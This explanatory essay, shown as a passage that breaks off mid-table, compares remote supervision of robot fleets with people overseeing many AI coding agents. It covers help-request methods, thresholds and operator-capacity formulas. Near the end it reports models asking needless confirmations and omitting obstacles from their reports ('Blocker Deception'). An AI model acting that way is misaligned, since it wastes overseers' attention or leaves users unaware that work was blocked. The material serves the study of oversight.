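# Supervising many AI agents with few people: what robot fleets teach

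## Robot fleets, remote operators and AI agents: the shared problem

A robot fleet is a group of robots that do the same kind of work in separate places, usually under the same control software, with a small staff on call. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and warehouse picking arms work this way. Each robot works without human help most of the time. When it meets something it cannot handle, it sends a help request over the internet, and a remote operator answers a question, steers the robot for a while or restarts it. Anything the operator does to change what the robot is doing is called an intervention.

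Software developers now supervise AI programs in a similar way. A coding program built on a language model can work on a task for minutes or hours, and one developer may run several at once, each stopping occasionally when it needs an answer. Both robots and these programs are agents, meaning that they carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each step.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one help request in detail. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent Waymo's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator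 in Novi, Michigan, wrongly replied "No", and the taxi drove on past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

At the start of 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he ran five agents in five numbered terminal tabs and got a system notification whenever one needed input (VentureBeat, *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow*). For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run coding agents side by side, most often three at a time. Some periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. One, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

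The robot companies have pushed the ratio of machines to people much further. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person if every vehicle were on the road at once. The staff answer specific requests rather than watch the cars, and the driving system can use or reject their advice.

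### Learning from people, and drifting away from them

A robot's behaviour comes from its policy, which is a learned rule, stored in a model's parameters, that turns observations into actions. A driving policy might take in the car's speed, heading and distance to the nearest obstacle, and output a steering angle and a new speed.

The simplest way to get a policy is to copy a person. Engineers record what someone sees and does while performing the task, then train a model to predict the action from the observation. This is behavioural cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. Its weakness is that a policy's actions determine what it sees next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about getting back from the edge. If a small error takes the policy towards the edge, it has almost no examples to follow and is likely to err again.

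*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step in situations like the recorded ones, and the task lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But the first error may put the copy in an unfamiliar situation, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. There are T chances to make that first error, and that error can lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes per run could be as high as 10, instead of 0.1. This is the worst case, but growth is quadratic on some problems.

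They also saw this in two video games. In the first, a human expert steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. Extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were all alike and the controller learned nothing from them about recovery. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the learned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right next to one.

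Their remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets itself into:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy, perhaps with the expert taking a share of the actions in early rounds, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole, and return to step 2.

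On the kart track, each round collected one lap of data, about 1,000 points. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. The theoretical guarantee also improves. The extra loss now grows as uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself visits and u is the most loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T. If the error can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. This matters for any agent that can take irreversible actions.

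Agents built on language models drift too. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) converted agents' runs into points in a numerical space and found that the mismatch with the expert's runs grew as a run went on. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the DAgger remedy on coding agents. Two small student models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, shared the turns of each task with a stronger teacher model, which also supplied its own choice of action at every turn. The students later solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing training method. The gain is evidence that correcting a learner on its own runs helps, but because the teacher was a model, it remains unclear how well busy people would do the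 correcting.

### Who decides when a person steps in

The original DAgger is awkward for human teachers. The person has to give the right action at each moment while a half-trained policy does some or all of the driving, so they have little sense of how their own steering affects the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues expected this to make the corrections worse. In their version, *HG-DAgger*, the person watches, takes over when the car gets into trouble, brings it back to safety and returns control. Only those recoveries go into the training data. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars. The resulting policies learned from fewer corrections and drove more like a person than policies from DAgger or behavioural cloning. They say the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

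Somebody in charge of fifty robots is in exactly that position. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use the term human-gated for schemes in which the person monitors the robot and decides when to take over, and robot-gated for those in which the robot asks. They measure the burden of a robot-gated scheme as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of times control passes to the person, L is the time lost in switching over and back, and I is the length of the intervention itself. There is no term for watching. In a human-gated scheme watching is most of the job, and it grows with every robot added, whether or not anything goes wrong. In a robot-gated scheme the work grows with the number of requests, which can fall as the policy improves. That is why only robot-gated schemes can stretch to large fleets.

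When robots ask for help matters even in a very small fleet. Hoque, Balakrishna and their co-authors had ten people look after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. When the robots followed the researchers' rule for when to ask, their performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the people's performance at their own task was 58% higher. The differences are large, but ten people is a small sample.

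A person who responds only to requests for help will miss silent failures, which are errors that trigger no request. Someone watching one robot closely has a chance of catching them.

Coding agents in 2026 fall between the two schemes. The agent decides when to ask, but the person has to keep watching to notice the question, which often appears in a window nobody is looking at. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. Requests for clarification and reports of errors were still the signals they missed most consistently.

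### Interactive fleet learning

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the robot-gated scheme from one robot and one person to many of each, and named the result interactive fleet learning. In this setting, M operators supervise N robots, with M much smaller than N. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), a plain-language account of the same work, mentions ratios of ten or more robots per operator.

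At each moment robot i is in some state sᵢ. Every robot runs the same policy, π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The operators' policy, π_H, is what a person would do in a given state. A grid of zeros and ones, with N rows for the robots and M columns for the operators, records who is helping whom. A 1 in row i and column j means that operator j is helping robot i. Each row and column has at most one 1, because an operator can help only one robot at a time and a robot gets at most one operator. An allocation rule, ω, fills in the grid at every step, using the states of all the robots and the current policy. Fleet-DAgger is a family of such rules, scored by their return on human effort, which is the fleet's total task reward divided by the human time spent helping it, scaled for the numbers of people and robots.

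Learning takes two lines:

D ← D ∪ {(sᵢ, π_H(sᵢ)) for every robot i that an operator is steering}

θ ← f(θ, D)

The operators' actions while steering go into one pooled dataset D, and a training procedure f uses D to update the parameters that all N robots share. A robot that has fallen over or become permanently stuck needs a hard reset, which takes an operator's time and adds nothing to D.

Because the robots share one policy, a correction given to one can change all of them. Such a shared update can be very large on real roads. In December 2025, after the US road-safety regulator had opened an inquiry into Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses, Waymo told the regulator it was issuing a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB account.

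The equations rest on two simplifications that do not always hold in real fleets. The first is that all operators follow the same policy π_H, which also serves as the standard of correct behaviour, so an operator's mistakes are added to D as if they were correct. The second is that the robots are independent of one another, unlike the members of a swarm, which coordinate on a common goal in a shared space. Robotaxis in one city are less independent than this. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) on the December 2025 outage that left San Francisco traffic signals dark cites images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. It also quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog and delayed some answers. The cars needed help at the same time because of the same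 outage, even though they made decisions separately.

### Where AI agents match a robot fleet

Most parts of a robot fleet have a counterpart among AI agents. Several of the matches are loose.

| Robot fleet | AI agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Coding session or other running agent | Close |
| One policy on every robot | One language model behind many sessions | Close |
| Help request | Question, error report, or approval prompt (a request for permission to take one action) | Close |
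| Advice, steering, hard reset | Answer, redirection, approval or refusal, restart | Close |
| Operator whose whole job is to help | User who also wants the task done | Loose |
| Robots in separate places | Agents that may share files or delegate to one another | Loose |
| Action at the speed of physical work | Output faster than anyone can read | Loose |
| Corrections pooled for retraining | Edits to instructions, memory or permission rules, and sometimes training | Loose |

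The close matches are enough to give both fields the same central problem. Foster (2026) describes something close to ω in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treating the oversight of many software agents as the allocation of scarce attention, with explicit rules for when an agent should pause and ask.

Independence is the weakest of the loose matches, because robots in separate workspaces are already independent, while developers have to keep their agents apart and some decide it isn't worth the effort. Eleven of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues divided their code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output, and one had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Others accept the risk, such as a developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) who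 runs three to eight agents at once, "most of them in the same folder". This developer had tried separate working copies but went back to the shared folder because it was faster.

The match with robot fleets weakens further when agents delegate to other agents. By June 2026, Cherny was managing a few hundred agents on an ordinary morning and tens of thousands on some days, he told a conference (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). He said that at that scale, another copy of Claude writes the prompts. A person then no longer sets N, and a request may go to another agent before it reaches a person. Foster considers it an open question which limits on authority and budget should carry over when one agent hands a goal to another.

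Coding agents also write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second for coding agents, against about 5.3 for an adult reader. Three agents working without a break would write about twenty times faster than their supervisor could read. A remote operator can, at least in principle, understand a stopped car's situation from a camera image, but a developer who returns to a stopped coding agent may first have to read a long log. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point to another strain on the developer, who has to pursue a goal through the agent while overseeing it.

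Corrections also spread differently. Nine of the 14 developers interviewed kept reusable instructions in text files or packaged skills that an agent can load. With these, a correction from one session can carry over to the next within minutes, without retraining.

Despite these differences, help requests from robotaxis and from AI agents in terminal tabs go through similar stages. The agent, or software monitoring it, decides to ask for help. A few people have to handle all the requests, and how many agents each person can keep working depends on how often requests come and how long they take. A rule or the operator's quick judgment determines which request comes first. An operator then answers, possibly wrongly and possibly late in a long, busy shift. Software may handle routine requests without anyone seeing them. Finally, the answer may be added to the data, instructions or permission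 rules that other agents use, changing what they all do next time.

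## How an agent decides to ask for help

An agent that calls for help needs a score for how likely it is to be in trouble, and a threshold above which it sends a request. In a robot fleet, a monitoring program usually computes the score at every step. The choice of score determines which kinds of trouble the program can detect, and the threshold determines how much of the operators' time the requests take up.

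The main robotics methods date from 2017 to 2024. In the coding agents that followed, the language model doing the task usually writes the question itself, as part of its ordinary output. These agents often have no numerical threshold to adjust, and how readily they ask depends on their training and instructions.

### Disagreement, unfamiliar situations and predicted failure

SafeDAgger, a method from 2017, estimated how far the robot's next action would differ from the one a person would take, and asked for help when the gap was large. Hoque and colleagues argue that this gap is a poor measure of danger, because a gripper can safely take many paths through open air but has to be precise when it closes on an object. With their method, ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when the situation is unfamiliar or it is likely to fail.

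The program detects unfamiliar situations by training several copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the person's recorded actions, and comparing the actions they choose. The copies choose similar actions in familiar situations, because they have all learned from similar examples, but their choices tend to differ when they have few relevant examples. An action is a list of numbers, such as the distance to move in each direction, so the program calculates how much each number varies across the copies and averages the results. If the average is high, it treats the situation as unfamiliar.

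Some familiar situations are also dangerous. A robot may have many examples of fitting a part into a tight space and still get it wrong, because there is so little room for error. ThriftyDAgger therefore has a second score:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q is a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal if it takes action a in state s. The estimate is discounted, so a success k steps away counts as γᵏ, where γ is a little below 1. If γ were 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 10 steps would have a risk score of about 0.1, and one certain to succeed in 50 steps would have a score of about 0.4. The score therefore reflects both the chance of failure and the distance from the goal. Hoque and his co-authors accept a rough estimate because it only has to separate risky states from the rest. In novel states, the robot asks for help whatever the risk score.

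They tested the two signals together and separately on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table gives the number of successes after training, first with no help available and then with a person on call. The last column counts only runs that succeeded.

| Method | What triggers help | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions per run with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
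| SafeDAgger | Predicted gap from the person's action | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 |
| LazyDAgger | The same gap, with a separate rule for stopping | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Predicted failure | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Disagreement among copies | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
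| ThriftyDAgger | Either signal | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |

The risk-only version rarely asked for help, and eight of its 20 runs failed even though a person was ready to step in. Using both risk and novelty, the robot asked about as often as with novelty alone and finished every run. Twenty runs of one simulated task are a small test, but a surgical robot trained with ThriftyDAgger gave a similar result when threading a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help.

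### Setting the threshold from a budget

In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses α, the share of steps on which the robot may ask for help. The program then computes a risk score for every state the robot has visited and sets the threshold so that a share α of those scores lies above it. This is easier for a fleet manager than choosing a threshold directly, because a manager is more likely to know how many requests the staff can handle than what a risk score of 0.6 means.

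Suppose 400 agents each take 50 steps an hour, or 20,000 in total. If the staff can handle requests on the riskiest 2% of steps, α is 0.02 and the threshold is the 98th percentile of recent scores. The fleet then sends about 400 requests an hour, an average of one per agent, assuming each high-scoring step produces its own request. In practice, an agent in trouble will often score high for several steps in a row, and one request can cover them all.

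Using two signals can double how often an agent asks for help. ThriftyDAgger applies the budget to novelty and risk separately. On the ring task, with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a switch to the person on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. If the 400 agents used two signals with a 2% budget for each, they could send up to 800 requests an hour. To stay within 400, the manager would have to divide the budget between the signals.

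The budget also holds only under normal conditions. The threshold is based on past scores, so a disturbance that affects many agents at once can push far more than 2% of steps above it. If a tenth of all steps exceeded the threshold, the staff would get 2,000 requests an hour. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut followed this pattern.

Raising the threshold along with the scores would bring the number of requests back to 400, but agents would no longer ask for help in situations that had triggered a request the day before. A percentile ranks steps against one another without measuring how dangerous they are. The worst 2% of steps may hardly need attention in a fleet that has become very reliable, while the other 98% may not be safe either after a faulty update. Hoque and his co-authors suggest lowering α at night, when fewer operators may be available. That would limit the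 operators' workload, but a situation that triggers a request at noon might not trigger one at midnight.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

If there is a single threshold and a robot's score hovers around it, control can pass back and forth between the robot and the operator many times. The operator steers for a moment, the score dips, the robot takes over, and the score rises again. Each switch takes time and interrupts the operator's other work.

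*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduces switching between robot and human control by using different conditions for starting and ending help, just as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Compared with SafeDAgger, it reduced switches by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks. On a real robot handling fabric, it also reduced switches by 60%, and the success rate was 60% higher.

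ThriftyDAgger, which came out later the same year, has a similar gap between its thresholds for requesting help and returning control. With a 1% budget, the robot requests help when its risk passes the 99th percentile. It gets control back only when its risk falls below the median and its proposed actions are close to the operator's. The second test needs no prediction, because the program can directly compare the robot's proposed actions with the operator's while the operator is steering.

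ThriftyDAgger's interventions are fewer but longer. During training on the ring task, each successful run took an average of 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions with ThriftyDAgger, against 3.89 interventions and 19.8 actions with SafeDAgger. Under the burden formula B = C × (L + I), with the switching time L measured in steps, the burden is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger. The two are equal when L is about 8 steps, and ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time when switching is slower. LazyDAgger needed 1.46 interventions and 13.2 actions, so ThriftyDAgger takes less time than LazyDAgger only when L is above about 52 steps. ThriftyDAgger did produce a much better policy for the extra effort.

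People seem to dislike frequent switching. In the ten-person trial of ThriftyDAgger, SafeDAgger averaged 22.1 interventions per session, LazyDAgger 10.0 and ThriftyDAgger 7.9. The volunteers reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or with HG-DAgger, which they had to watch constantly.

### Predicting trouble with a world model

Disagreement and unfamiliarity describe the robot's current situation. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to spot trouble a little earlier. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, supervises robot arms that use one policy for many household tasks, such as opening doors and putting bowls on plates. It uses a world model to predict what will happen next. The model compresses each recent camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers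 will change over the next several steps. It generates several predictions because more than one future is possible.

Sirius-Fleet then checks the predicted futures in two ways. First, a classifier detects signs of failure, having been trained on earlier interventions in which the researchers labeled the moments just before an operator stepped in as failures. Second, the system groups past situations into clusters and measures how far each predicted future lies from the nearest cluster. If the average distance is too large, the system treats the future as unfamiliar. A warning from either check alerts an operator, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over.

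The thresholds change as the robots improve. For unfamiliarity, the system puts the threshold at a percentile θ of the distances found in past data:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2u)

where u is the share of steps the robot handles without a person. When the robot handles half the steps, θ is about 91.6, so roughly 8% of past situations would count as unfamiliar. When it handles 90%, θ is about 94.2 and the figure falls to about 6%. Liu and colleagues print this formula with the human share of steps in place of u. That would make the system more cautious as the robot improved, the opposite of what they describe and plot, so u is almost certainly what they meant.

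Liu and colleagues ran the system for three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, people watched everything because the warning system had no interventions to learn from yet. On ten tasks with a real arm, the policy's success rate without help rose from 25% to 52.5% and then 71.5%. With warnings and human help, it was 92.5% in the second round and 96.3% in the third. The robots still needed a lot of attention. The study measured return on human effort by dividing the success rate by one plus the human share of the work, and the third-round score of 0.776 implies that people did roughly a quarter of the work. The study used five operators and one type of arm, on slow tasks where a person could easily correct a mistake.

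The system may also fail to learn from some types of failure. After the first round, operators look only when it sends a warning, so a type of failure that triggers no warning will produce no intervention and no new training example. Missed failures also lower the rate of human intervention, which counts as better performance and leads the system to relax its threshold further. An independent record of how each run ended would expose the problem.

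### A statistical guarantee, and its conditions

None of these thresholds comes with a promise about how often the robot will succeed. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offered one for robots that use a language model to plan. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works like this:

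1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

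The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a set of cases with known answers to decide which options to keep. Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time and has 400 such cases. For each case, the program subtracts the model's confidence in the right answer from 1, so a high result means low confidence in the right answer. The program then sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes number 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. If that result is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and the program keeps every option with at least that much confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead with it.

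The guarantee follows from how the cases are ranked. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 known ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the ranking. It has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of landing in one of the lowest 341 places, where the right option stays on the list. This is an average over many possible sets of known cases, so Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to ensure that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they rank each whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the right answer at any step.

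The model's confidence figures don't have to be accurate for this to work. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured the last two answer letters and avoided the first two, whatever options they stood for. It still met the 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

For a fleet, the most important condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the known ones. A threshold set on ordinary days carries no guarantee during a city-wide power cut. It also doesn't automatically carry over to a retrained model, whose confidence figures may differ. Labelling 400 new cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is manageable after an occasional update but not after every small one.

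KnowNo also assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the step. In a test in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed 76% of the tasks.

Guaranteeing a success rate can take a lot of human time. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, 76% of KnowNo's plans were correct, but it asked for help in 92% of trials and on 58% of steps. At that rate, the fleet of 400 agents would send 11,600 requests an hour. A fleet manager can use KnowNo to set the success rate or ThriftyDAgger's budget to set the approximate number of requests, but has to improve the policy to meet targets for both.

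### Needless requests and silent failures

All of these methods can fail to ask for help when it is needed, or ask when it isn't. Suppose a robot can go around a box on either side. If half the copies of its policy steer left and half steer right, the disagreement score is high even though both routes are fine. Robots in the physical trial of Fleet-DAgger sent needless requests for this reason. KnowNo has a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a soda and would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. They adjust the calibration for cases like this, but the robot still asks if both drinks stay on the list.

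The other mistake is a silent failure, where the agent goes wrong without asking for help. Copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations can all learn the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like competence. A language model can also wrongly put nearly all its confidence in the metal bowl. KnowNo limits how often the right option drops off the robot's list, which is the only way the robot can go wrong without asking, but it can't identify those cases. Even with the target raised to 99%, 20,000 separate decisions an hour could include up to 200 silent errors.

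A lower threshold for asking for help catches more failures but also produces more needless requests. Operators see every needless request and can complain about it, while a failure that an agent doesn't report may not be discovered until much later, if at all. This tends to push the threshold up. To find out how many failures go unreported, someone has to check agents that did not ask for help.

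### When language-model agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often a coding agent asks for clarification, using 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

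Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. A robot's request usually means that it may be about to fail, but many of Claude Code's questions were about what the user wanted, and a better model would still have to ask some of them.

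People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked but didn't. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Experienced users interrupted the tool in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They were also more likely to let it run without approving each action. Newer users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did it in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. In robotics terms, these users have moved towards a human-gated scheme, which is hard to sustain when supervising many agents.

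The rise in questions on harder tasks suggests that the model can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but it is weaker evidence that the model asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong times or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the results. Claude itself also categorized the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

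Developers of these models now work on both of the mistakes that robots make. In safety tests, OpenAI checked GPT-5.4 Thinking for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a behaviour it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as a form of deception. Its later model GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself and, according to OpenAI, asks when the answer could change the outcome. Hoque and colleagues objected to SafeDAgger on similar grounds, arguing that a difference between two actions matters only where it affects the result.

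GPT-6 Astra can also ask a question in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes reasonable assumptions where it can, but waits before making consequential decisions. A slow reply therefore delays the work less than it would with a robot that has to stop. However, the agent may build a lot of work on a wrong assumption, or fail to recognise that a decision is consequential.

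Silent failures remain a problem in newer models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section called "Blocker Deception".

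In these cases the agent ran into a definite obstacle but didn't mention it in its report to the user. A better estimate of uncertainty might not fix that. But a missing file usually leaves an error message in the agent's log, so a separate program can detect the error and send the help request itself. That program would miss a wrong guess about what the user wanted, because the guess leaves no error message, and the work can look finished until someone tries to use it.

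## How many agents one person can supervise

Once agents start sending requests, the size of a fleet depends on how much of an operator's time each agent takes. Fan-out is the number of agents that one operator can keep working acceptably. Robotics researchers worked out a simple formula for it in the early 2000s, but the formula overestimates fan-out, mainly because it leaves out the time agents spend waiting.

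### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose an operator gives a robot an instruction and turns to something else. The robot does well for a while, then slows down or stops when it meets something the instruction didn't cover. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, plot the robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls with the time since anyone last attended to it. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above it. The interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working well again.

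Each robot therefore takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time, and the fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

An agent that works alone for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help takes up 5% of an operator's time, so one operator can supervise 20 such agents, a fan-out of 20. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, the time it can run unattended, so its fan-out is about 1. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to study how a robot's autonomy and control design free up an operator's time for other robots.

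Under the formula, one person can supervise more agents if neglect time is longer or interaction time is shorter, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time. A developer who writes a detailed specification for a coding agent faces the same trade-off. Neglect time can also be a misleading measure of progress. Slower robots take longer to reach the next obstacle, so one person can supervise more of them without getting any more done.

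Neglect time was hard to measure. For *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that operators often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end. They also gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Dividing activity time by interaction time gave a better estimate of fan-out. For the same reason, a coding agent that can work alone for an hour has a much shorter neglect time in practice if its user checks on it every ten minutes.

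Interaction time also depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do, and giving the command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and if the robots are all in different situations, remembering does too. If rereading logs raised the interaction time from 3 minutes to 4 in the example above, the fan-out would fall from 20 to about 15.

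The direct way to find the fan-out is to add robots until another one no longer increases the work done. This takes many trials, so Olsen and Wood instead gave people more robots than they could manage and counted how many were active on average. Both methods can underestimate fan-out when the task has too little work for all the robots. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, however good the operator is. A software project with three separable pieces of work similarly limits how many agents are useful.

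### Adding waiting time

A fan-out of 20 assumes that each agent needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one, but real requests overlap. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also accounts for the time drones spend waiting for their operator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has a queue of decisions to make, or has lost track of the situation, as happened to the developers who found coding agents waiting unnoticed.

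To see the effect on fan-out, consider what the original formula implies about stopped agents. With 20 agents and perfect turn-taking, one agent is always stopped, and it is the one getting help. If each agent also waits for a time WT, every stop lasts WT + IT. The number of agents that keeps the average at one stopped agent is then:

FO = 1 + NT / (WT + IT)

The fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5 if the operator takes 3 minutes to get to each request, and to 4 if the operator takes 16 minutes.

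Whether an average of one stopped agent is too many depends on the work. A robotaxi waiting at a junction can block a street, while a coding agent waiting for an answer may only finish later. A supervisor who can tolerate several idle agents can run more agents in total, though each extra agent adds less to the total output than the one before.

### How waits grow as an operator gets busier

How long an agent waits for help depends on the operator's utilisation, the share of working time spent handling requests. Suppose each agent asks for help once an hour on average and each request takes 3 minutes. Fourteen agents then produce 42 minutes of work an hour, a utilisation of 70%. Utilisation rises to 90% with 18 agents and 95% with 19.

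The simplest formula in queueing theory, for one person serving one queue, gives the average wait before help begins:

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the average time per request and ρ is the utilisation. With 14 agents, the wait is 3 × 0.7 / 0.3, or 7 minutes. It rises to 27 minutes with 18 agents and 57 minutes with 19. The nineteenth agent adds only 3 minutes of work an hour but lengthens every agent's wait by 30 minutes.

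An operator can only catch up on a backlog in spare time. With 18 agents there are 6 spare minutes an hour, and with 19 there are 3, so recovering from a cluster of requests takes about twice as long. With 20 agents there is no spare time, so the queue keeps growing, even though the original fan-out formula allows 20.

The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that most are short while a few are long. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the average waits would be half as long. The formula also gives long-run averages. At 95% utilisation, a queue that starts empty takes days to approach its average length, so a team that clears its backlog every evening would have shorter waits.

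A more serious problem for small groups is that the formula assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate however many agents are already waiting. If five of 19 agents have stopped, only 14 can run into new trouble, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. Factory planners use a different calculation for mechanics who look after a fixed set of machines, and it suits this case better. The table below applies it to agents that work for an average of 57 minutes, then stop until an operator has helped them.

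| Agents | Operator's time filled | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait if stopped agents cannot ask again | Average number of agents stopped in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.8 |
| 14 | 70% | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.5 |
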